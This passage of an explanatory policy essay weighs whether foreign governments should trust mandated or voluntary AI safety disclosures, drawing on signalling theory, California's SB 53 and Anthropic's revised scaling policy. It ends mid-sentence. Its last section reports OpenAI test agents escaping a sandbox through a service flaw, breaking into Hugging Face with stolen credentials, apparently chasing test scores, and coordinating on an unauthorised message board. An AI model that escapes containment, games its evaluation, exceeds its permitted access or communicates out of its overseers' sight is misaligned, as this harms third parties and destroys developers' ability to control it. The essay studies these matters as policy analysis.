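# Mandated and voluntary AI safety disclosures as evidence for foreign governments

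## What a foreign government can learn from an AI company's disclosures

AI safety disclosures are documents in which a company that builds AI models describes what could go wrong with them and what it is doing about it. Some are mandated, meaning that a law requires the company to publish or file them, and the rest are voluntary. Large developers usually produce both kinds, which can look much alike.

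Unlike most readers of an AI company's disclosures, foreign officials do not live under the same laws as the company. A government reading an overseas developer's account of its own safety tests (the receiving government) usually cannot subpoena the company, inspect its offices or fine it for lying. It has the text, whatever its own experts and intelligence services can add, and its opinion of the country where the developer mainly operates (the home state).

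### Why one country worries about another's models

An AI agent can accidentally cause damage anywhere the internet reaches. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported cases in which their systems had acted outside the environments meant to contain them. In one of these, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed these admissions to its readers in *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026). The article shows that Chinese state media pay attention to what American developers report about themselves, but it doesn't show what Chinese officials concluded from those reports.

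Deliberate misuse crosses borders just as easily, since a criminal in one country can use a model from a second to attack a hospital in a third. Before US-China talks in September 2026, the US government wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Theft makes both problems worse because anyone who steals a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) can run it without the developer's safeguards, so poor security at one company can put other countries at risk.

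Governments also fear that a rival is secretly pulling ahead. A tank is hard to disguise as civilian equipment, but the same general-purpose model can summarise both sales reports and intelligence intercepts. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that states struggle to work out each other's intentions because civilian models can be cheaply converted to military use. If governments sign agreements to limit AI development, some will see an advantage in breaking them, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want ways to check compliance that do not depend on goodwill.

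### Four documents and the route they travel

Four kinds of document carry most of the relevant information.

- A safety framework is a developer's standing plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, names dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons and sets levels at which OpenAI promises stronger safeguards.
- A system card comes out with a particular model and describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, covers what testers got the model to do and what the company changed before release. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess the danger from their models more broadly.
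- An incident report is an account of something that actually happened, such as the escapes of 2026.
- A confidential risk summary goes to an authority that keeps it out of public view. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, large developers send the state's emergency services office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models in internal use.

A disclosure scheme can give some recipients more detail than others. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers share details of training runs only with governments. Developers would share test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts, but a developer would have to contribute information to receive any. The agencies they suggest as recipients are American and British, the two governments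 with which the leading developers already had arrangements.

Other governments depend on choices made by the developer and its home state's regulator. The developer decides what to test and write down, and the regulator decides what to check, what to keep secret and what to pass on. Anyone can download a published system card, but if foreign officials believe it because the home state punishes lies, they are still relying heavily on the regulator. A confidential summary goes to the regulator and reaches other governments only if someone forwards it.

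The home government can also intervene in access that companies used to give foreign governments directly. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models from American companies. In September 2026, the White House wanted a US review to come first, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). If the home government can intervene even with an ally that has its own testing institute, a rival should expect less access.

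### The company's practice and the state's conduct

A receiving government is trying to learn about both the company and its home state, and it can easily confuse the two. It wants to know whether the company tests its models properly, guards the weights and reports failures. It also wants to know how the home state behaves, including what its armed forces do with AI and whether it enforces its own rules.

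A company's disclosures are mostly evidence about the company itself. A system card can be entirely accurate and still contain no information about what a defence ministry does with the model after adapting it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in a 2023 brief that private firms' incentives may diverge from those of the state where they have their headquarters. A careful company may be based in a country with an aggressive government, so the conduct of one doesn't prove how the other behaves.

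*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses the hardest version of the problem about states, which is how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI-enabled advantage to crush them. The paper considers costly signals and "foreclosure guarantees" (steps that would make the feared action difficult or impossible), but publishing test results for a commercial chatbot is neither.

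A disclosure law carries some information about the government that passed it. CSET counts licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms among the commitments whose costs are present from the start, and a legislature that burdens its own leading companies has shown it will bear some cost. SB 53, however, is evidence about the government of California rather than the federal government, which controls the armed forces.

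### When a statement should change anyone's mind

Suppose officials think it is an even bet whether a foreign developer tests its models carefully. They then read a statement in which the developer assures them that it does. By Bayes' rule, the value of the statement depends on how much likelier a careful developer is to make it than a careless one:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(statement if careful) / P(statement if careless)

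If 90% of careful developers would make the statement and 90% of careless ones would too, the ratio is 1 and the officials should stay at 50%. If only 30% of careless ones would, the ratio is 3, and they should move to 75%. (The percentages are invented for illustration.)

Theorists call it pooling when good and bad senders say the same thing. It usually results from cheap talk, which is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. A clear example from the AI industry is "We take safety extremely seriously."

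A costly signal escapes pooling because a sender with bad intentions or poor practice would find it too expensive. Let B be what a developer gains when others take it for careful. The signal separates the two types if

cost to a careful developer < B < cost to a careless developer

The cost of a disclosure is evidence that a company is careful only if a careless company would have to spend more to produce the same thing. Officials therefore can't infer care from the expense of a polished 200-page report if a careless company could commission one for the same money.

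CSET sorts costly signals into four kinds. A company or state can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every AI model. It can sink costs at the outset, for example in large testing facilities. It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as continuing verification of its systems. Or it can pay costs up front that it may recover over time, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret. A safety framework mostly ties a company's hands, so its value as a signal depends on someone noticing when the company breaks it, which is often hard to do from abroad.

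Cheap talk can still be informative, though. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crises in which a threatened state can back down, stand firm, find new allies, arm itself or strike first. In the model, even diplomatic cheap talk between adversaries can change what each believes about the other's intentions, because a statement can provoke a reaction. Something similar may hold for a company that admits a dangerous failure, because the admission can prompt an investigation. That would make bad news more believable than good news, but this is an inference from a model of diplomatic crises, not a finding about AI companies.

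The political scientist Robert Jervis drew an older distinction, between signals and indices, in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. Signals are statements or gestures that an actor can produce easily. Indices are evidence of how the actor will behave that is too hard to fake, or too closely tied to the actor's basic characteristics. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, treats the pair as the forerunner of "cheap talk" and "costly signals", though the match is loose because an index need not be a message or even intentional.

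An AI developer's published promise to delay unsafe models is a signal. Dropping a release over safety concerns and losing the revenue, as OpenAI did in September 2026, is closer to an index. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) similarly distinguishes "natural" signals, which organisations produce in the course of their ordinary work, from "artificial" ones such as model cards (short documents describing a model) and agreements to allow audits. Nearly everything in the four kinds of document is artificial. Incident reports are the partial exception, because the events they describe may leave traces that others can find.

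Indices can mislead too. Jervis studied how actors manipulate them, and his later work stressed that decision-makers tend to see what they expect. Officials who are already sure that a rival's companies are fronts for its army may read a cancelled release as a trick. In the formula above, their starting belief is so low that a ratio of 3 barely changes it.

### Confidence-building measures

Cold War governments had the same trouble with each other's armies. One response was to adopt confidence-building measures, which are steps that make states less likely to misread each other's conduct. Hotlines are the best-known example, and others include inviting foreign observers to military exercises and exchanging data on troop movements.

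In 2023 OpenAI and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on possible AI equivalents of military confidence-building measures. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list incident sharing and system cards among the results. They reason that armies knew where their own tanks were, but private companies build most of the leading AI models, so a measure that involves only governments leaves out the people who know most. System cards are also practical because they can give outsiders a picture of what a model can do without access to the model or the research details needed to copy it.

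Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) argue in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that if a developer has already disclosed a flaw in its model, and a military system built on that model later misbehaves because of the flaw, the claim that it was a malfunction is easier to believe. This seems to be the best argument for routine technical disclosures, because the company makes them before anyone has a reason to invent an excuse.

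The 2023 proceedings acknowledge that outsiders struggle to verify what is in a system card. The card often describes a base model, the version before safety training, while outsiders can use only the later, safer version. Adversaries may also have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. The workshop proposed pairing the documents with joint testing. Even a good channel can go unused. In February 2023, the Chinese military declined a hotline call from the US defence secretary during the crisis over a Chinese balloon.

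Governments have since taken up part of the idea. In September 2026, US officials proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, considers the resulting plans confidence-building rather than arms control because they include no means of verification or enforcement. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report mistrust and accusations of AI theft around the effort. Former officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, recommend safety talks partly because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably knows this too, which gives it a reason to share less.

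### Brundage's case for showing that AI is benign

The fullest statement of why all this matters comes from Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. To signal benignness credibly, writes Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, is to demonstrate that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders would need high confidence on four points:

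1. The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves take what they need to do so.
2. Its statements about assessing and reducing risks are complete and accurate.
3. Its statements about how people use its technology are complete and accurate.
4. It has no current plan to harm others, and any change of plan would show early enough for them to respond.

The second and third points directly concern disclosures. Completeness is a much harder standard to meet than accuracy, because a company can keep its disclosures accurate by leaving out whatever looks bad.

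He argues that the need is urgent because companies and militaries will cut corners to keep up with rivals if they cannot tell whether those rivals are being careful. Being able to tell would give them room to slow down. In his view, voluntary pledges had not established credibility, and he cites public distrust and policymakers' appetite for going further. Legal requirements could help because no company would then take the commercial risk of being the only one to share information. He would add neutral auditors, rewards for whistleblowers anywhere in the world, and tracking of the computing power that large AI projects need.

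Brundage expects claims about AI to be hard to verify. He cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show that verification is difficult even for cars. The scandal also shows that compulsion alone isn't enough, since Volkswagen cheated on tests that the law required. As a more hopeful example, he cites inspections of chemical factories, which check for weapons production while protecting trade secrets. He also concedes that some states may prefer to look dangerous as a deterrent.

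### From pledges to laws

In 2023 leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations. They kept these pledges unevenly, and more promises followed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on the largest training runs, but his successor rescinded it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter safety bill in September 2024 and asked for expert advice. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found "systemic opacity" in key areas and recommended publication requirements and independent checks. California enacted SB 53 that September, after industry lobbying had weakened it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The EU's duties for general-purpose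 models also began to apply in 2025, and New York and Illinois have laws that take effect in January 2027. After the incidents of 2026, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). China has instead required companies to file with its regulators since 2023.

### Which kind deserves more belief

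Foreign governments increasingly read disclosures that AI companies were required to make. Should they trust these more or less than what the companies would have released anyway?

Mandated disclosures may deserve more trust than voluntary ones because a company that discloses voluntarily can leave out embarrassing test results or publish nothing in a bad year. A law can fix the topics and timing of disclosures and penalize false statements, which gives companies with something to hide a stronger reason not to lie. It also covers developers that would otherwise have stayed silent, so officials can compare companies.

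The opposing argument is that when disclosure is optional, the decision to disclose helps tell developers apart, and a mandate removes that information. Once everyone must file, a filing mainly shows that the company obeys the law, and its lawyers have every reason to prefer wording general enough to fit any company and hard to prove false. Enforcement is also up to the company's home state, and a government that regards that state as a rival may doubt that it would ever punish its own leading companies for misleading foreigners.

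Both sides describe a sound mechanism, and both mechanisms can operate on the same document. Which one has the stronger effect depends on how much a developer actually risks by lying under a given law, how much developers would have disclosed without it, and whether the foreign government trusts the enforcer. There is little direct evidence of what officials believe after reading these documents, so much of the argument has to rest on theory and on the record of other industries.

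## What a company reveals by disclosing voluntarily

When no law requires a developer to publish, its decision to publish is itself evidence. The developer has seen its own test results and knows how well it guards its model weights, and good news is easier to publish than bad. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately concluded that, under the right conditions, almost every company will disclose voluntarily, even those with poor results. Economists call this process unravelling.

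### How unravelling works

Suppose developers' safety quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and wants foreign officials to rate it as highly as possible. It can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't lie.

Officials who know only that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 will guess that a silent developer scores 50, the average. A developer at 80 loses 30 points of reputation by keeping quiet, so it publishes, and so does everyone else above 50. The developers still silent average 25, and once officials lower their guess to match, those between 25 and 50 publish too. The guess falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and the tenth guess is about 0.1.

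More generally, if every developer below some score t stays silent, officials should estimate a silent developer's score as t/2. A developer just below t would then do better by publishing, and this holds for every t except 0. These steps don't have to happen one at a time, because officials who can follow the reasoning will assume from the start that a silent company has the worst score.

If this worked in practice, disclosure laws would be mostly pointless, and publishing would earn a company little credit for honesty. A developer that scores 15 would publish because silence would look even worse, so officials would learn its score but would have no reason to think it unusually candid.

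### Why it stalls for frontier AI

The argument assumes that outsiders can check a disclosure, that disclosing is free, and that everyone knows the company has the information. None of these conditions fully holds for frontier AI developers.

If a developer whose true score is 20 can claim 90 without being caught, every developer will claim 90 and officials won't be able to tell them apart. How serious this problem is depends on how easily a claim can be checked. Anyone with an account can test how well a released model writes software. A foreign government can't similarly test a statement about which employees can copy the weights, or about a model that only the company's own staff use. Unravelling should therefore work better for the capabilities of released models than for security or internal models.

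Suppose publishing also puts a developer at a disadvantage equivalent to losing 10 points, through delays or lost secrets. A developer at the threshold t now publishes only if t − 10 is more than t/2, so t must be above 20. Everyone below 20 stays silent, and officials read silence as 10. If the disadvantage is 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent.

Disclosure is probably becoming more expensive for companies. CDT (2025), a digital-rights group in Washington, told California's AI working group that more capable models may earn more, so a company loses more if transparency rules delay a release. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing with the US government to prove insufficient as transparency gets more expensive. Some careful companies also have good reasons to withhold information, since a detailed account of how they protect their model weights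 would help someone steal them.

Finally, a developer may stay silent because it never ran the test. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a given developer has run it, and that those that haven't run it are no worse than the rest. Unravelling then stops at a score of about 41, because developers that scored lower can hide among those that didn't test. Even if officials are 90% sure that the developer ran the test, those that scored below about 24 can still hide. Outsiders know least about the testing of unreleased models, so silence about those models should be hardest to interpret.

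### How people actually read silence

Even if all these conditions hold, unravelling needs readers who are suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. The experimenters also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and asked receivers about their beliefs.

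Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on the reactions they expected from receivers, which they predicted accurately on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

On the 0 to 100 scale, imagine officials who can't bring themselves to read silence as anything worse than 40. Every developer below 40 then keeps quiet. The silent developers average 20, so officials overrate them by 20 points. (These numbers are an illustration, not results from the experiment.)

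A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose. Foreign officials are presumably more suspicious than the average shopper, and may even be too suspicious when the company comes from a rival state. But they get very little feedback, so a government that thinks too well of a silent developer may not discover its mistake until something goes wrong, if it ever does.

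### Disclosures as costly signals

Officials who can't check a statement can still ask what it cost the sender to make. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, sorts costly signals into four kinds. The political scientist Quek derives the same four in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does next. When a state builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost.

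| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the bill depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A system card that required expensive new tests |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, following through recovers some of the cost | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | A promise to publish regular risk reports |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | A safety framework with a promise to pause |

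Quek wrote about states, so fitting AI documents into the last column takes some interpretation. Most real disclosures are also mixtures. For instance, a safety framework may also commit the company to years of testing.

Quek then tested the four mechanisms in experiments. For sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs, only expensive signals were more credible than free ones. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. If the same holds for AI companies, publishing a routine system card should add very little to a developer's credibility, since writing one costs almost nothing compared with training the model, though the card's contents may still be useful.

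The case study of language models in *Decoding Intentions* points the same way. Researchers liked OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, but it did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was careful. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier, and competitors were hurrying to catch up. Google created a "green lane" to get products through review faster. The brief contrasts this with Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar, and gave up possible revenue by waiting. (Toner was on OpenAI's board when the brief came out.)

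According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave only selected technology partners access to the model, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. A company that didn't believe its own warnings would have had less reason to give up the sales from a general release.

A company's restraint is evidence about the company only if it chose that restraint, and outsiders can't always tell whether it did. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that called on developers to voluntarily submit models for safety testing 30 days before general release. The same month, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly because the US government had asked it to. A foreign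 official could easily have mistaken the limited release for OpenAI's own caution.

### What companies published after promising the White House

The best evidence on how voluntary disclosure works in practice comes from the pledges that AI companies made to the White House starting in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

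A company got a point only if the researchers found public evidence that it had done what the item described. A zero could mean that the company had done nothing, or that it had done the work without disclosing it. The researchers in effect treated silence as bad news, much as Grossman and Milgrom's officials would. This is a bit harsh, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly.

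The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The individual items are more revealing than the totals:

| Item | Companies with a point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
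| Reports inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Reports safety evaluations | 5 |
| Tests for all the risks named in the pledge | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

Every company described its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities sell products. Fewer than a third published safety evaluations. This is roughly what one would expect if unravelling works only for good news that customers can check. It doesn't prove that, though, because the signatories included companies such as Palantir and Salesforce, whose main business is not building frontier models. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically.

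Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, which is one of the things foreign governments most want to know about. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because Palantir gets no points in the text and full marks in the table. Both figures are low, but they measure what companies published about their security rather than how secure they were. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that too much openness about security can weaken it.

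OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that shared non-public information with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Those agreements were with the companies' home government, so the score is not evidence that other governments received any of the results.

The pledges were also hard to break in any obvious way. For example, they included a general promise to protect children but set no standard for keeping it. The White House also created no mechanism to monitor companies, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its word. The study also can't show whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour, since they may have got points for things they would have done anyway.

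### Promises that a company can take back

Some voluntary commitments are clear enough that others can tell when a company breaks them. CDT cites reporting that Google violated its 2023 commitment to publish reports for all significant new public models, and argues that purely voluntary commitments are unstable because companies' incentives change. A company can also get out of a commitment by rewriting it, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

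Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. Early versions set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. They implied that Anthropic would stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) drops that implied promise to pause.

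It also weakens Anthropic's earlier commitment to eventually protect its model weights against theft by hostile states. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that this standard now appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. The company still commits to the safeguards it already had. A government that had counted on the stronger protection, perhaps because it feared a third country would steal a model, could do nothing about the change. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose revisions, and its board approves them.

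In exchange, outsiders get more reporting. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report has to give an overall assessment of the danger and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving safeguards, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". (Anthropic deals with its legal duties in another document.)

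Anthropic can redact the public version of a Risk Report to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. It must get an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and the redactions are significant. Anthropic itself decides whether a report meets each condition. It says it is working towards using outside review more generally.

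Anthropic defends the revision as a response to a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Williams and Freund largely accept this. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Removing that disincentive should make the company's reports more candid. They also welcome the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access.

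A pause would have been a believable signal because Anthropic would have given up a great deal to make it. Williams and Freund doubt that a report that admits to unacceptable risk but defends carrying on would get the same reaction. They also worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They first reacted negatively to the revision but came to see it more favourably after studying it closely.

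How much officials lost when Anthropic revised its pause commitment in February 2026 depends on how reliable that commitment had been. It had always contained an escape clause. The original clause covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent protections. Many readers still took the commitment as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Officials who read it that way were giving it too much weight, and the revision brought the text closer to what the company was likely to do.

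Under the new policy, some of Anthropic's conduct also depends on what it can learn about its competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can contain catastrophic risk, it promises to match their safety and to delay its own models until it does. But Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little information to tell whether this condition is met. Uninformative disclosures by a developer in one country can therefore release a developer in another from a promise to slow down.

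Of the four kinds of signal, Anthropic has replaced a promise that tied its hands with one it fulfils in instalments. Quek notes that a sender may stop after the first instalments unless it is irrevocably committed to the later ones. Anthropic could publish risk reports for a year and then revise its policy again. Quek's remedy is to back the instalments with something that deters the sender from stopping. A law that penalises a developer for failing to report is one way to do that.

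## What California, New York and Illinois require

Since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that fails to report. According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, so SB 53 has often helped to shape the American system cards that foreign officials read.

### Who SB 53 covers

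AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted law, which sets two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train one. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in combined revenue the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

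Later training counts towards the total. If a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the sum is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. Outsiders may have no way to check that sum. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the thresholds, and in doing so it must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered.

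The revenue test favours a company with rich investors and few customers. Such a company still has to publish a basic report when it releases a frontier model, but the report only has to cover matters like the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, and can omit the model's dangers. Lawmakers originally set the threshold at $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill passed.

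The definitions don't mention where a developer is based. A Chinese company that passed both thresholds would fit them, though California would presumably struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business there.

### What developers publish and what they file

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
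| Transparency report | All frontier developers, but only large ones must cover risk | By the time they release a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases a suitable authority such as the police |

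In its framework, a large developer must describe its approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, so a company could comply by accurately describing a weak approach.

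However, a developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can seek a fine if it doesn't. This makes a voluntary promise of the tied-hands kind legally binding until the company rewrites it, which it may do at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore wouldn't prevent a developer from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in its voluntary policy.

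Large developers must summarize their risk assessments in the transparency report, give the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include all this in a system card, so a single card may mix mandated and voluntary disclosures. To tell which disclosures were mandated, foreign officials would need to read the card alongside the statute.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to anyone other than outside testers. It can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing anything specifically about it. The state gets the quarterly summaries instead. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments of internal models public, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

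The quarterly summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't list foreign governments as recipients. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report that anonymises and combines information about incidents, so readers may learn roughly what went wrong but not at which company.

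### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The risk assessments, the quarterly summaries and much of the framework concern only "catastrophic risk". For a danger to qualify, the model must contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
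- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 doesn't require the victims to be American, which helps foreign governments. But an attack that did $900 million of damage to another country's banks would fall below the threshold. A much worse attack would probably also be excluded if criminals directed the model at every step, because the cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. A developer may well assess that danger anyway, but the law doesn't require it to tell anyone.

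The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", an exclusion lawmakers added while narrowing the bill. Suppose the US military adapts a commercial model to plan cyber operations against a rival. If the operations are lawful, presumably under American law, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to assess the risk they pose to the rival or mention it in its framework. A rival government therefore can't infer anything about military use from a California framework that doesn't mention it.

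### Redactions, false statements and fines

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer decides first what to remove, and the permitted reasons are similar to those Anthropic allows itself in its voluntary Risk Reports, so a mandated document isn't necessarily more complete than a voluntary one. The national security exception is a particular problem for a rival state, because developers can use it to keep information from that state.

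The false-statement rule bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. Both prohibitions extend beyond the documents the law requires, so a false claim in a voluntary blog post could also break the rule.

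A statement doesn't break the rule if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that competently tests a model, announces that the model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and turns out to be wrong should not be in violation. A company that sincerely believed the same thing but never ran a test would have a harder time defending its statement, because the statement must also have been reasonable.

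Because SB 53 does not count lawful federal activity as a source of catastrophic risk, a developer that misled foreigners about the dangers of the US military's lawful use of its model would not break the first part of the rule. Another law might apply, but SB 53 gives foreign officials no extra reason to believe a developer's statements about those dangers.

California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the fine, according to the penalty section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the penalty section doesn't cover them.

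Sources disagree about how far the state can check what it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, while public bodies get the power to verify what companies claim. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify anything, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

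ARI's argument fits the text of the law better. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The Office of Emergency Services mostly reads the companies' own summaries. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The reporting duty did not cover a July 2026 incident that was one of the most serious involving AI up to that point. OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software libraries. They found a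 previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network, and reached one with internet access.

They then broke into Hugging Face, partly by using stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected it, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI only later connected the attack to its own test.

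OpenAI said the models suspected that Hugging Face held the answers to the test. But METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack seemed mainly interested in how OpenAI scored the test rather than in stealing answers. METR also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board.

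California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. KQED gave a more specific explanation, which was that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute is narrower than that. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

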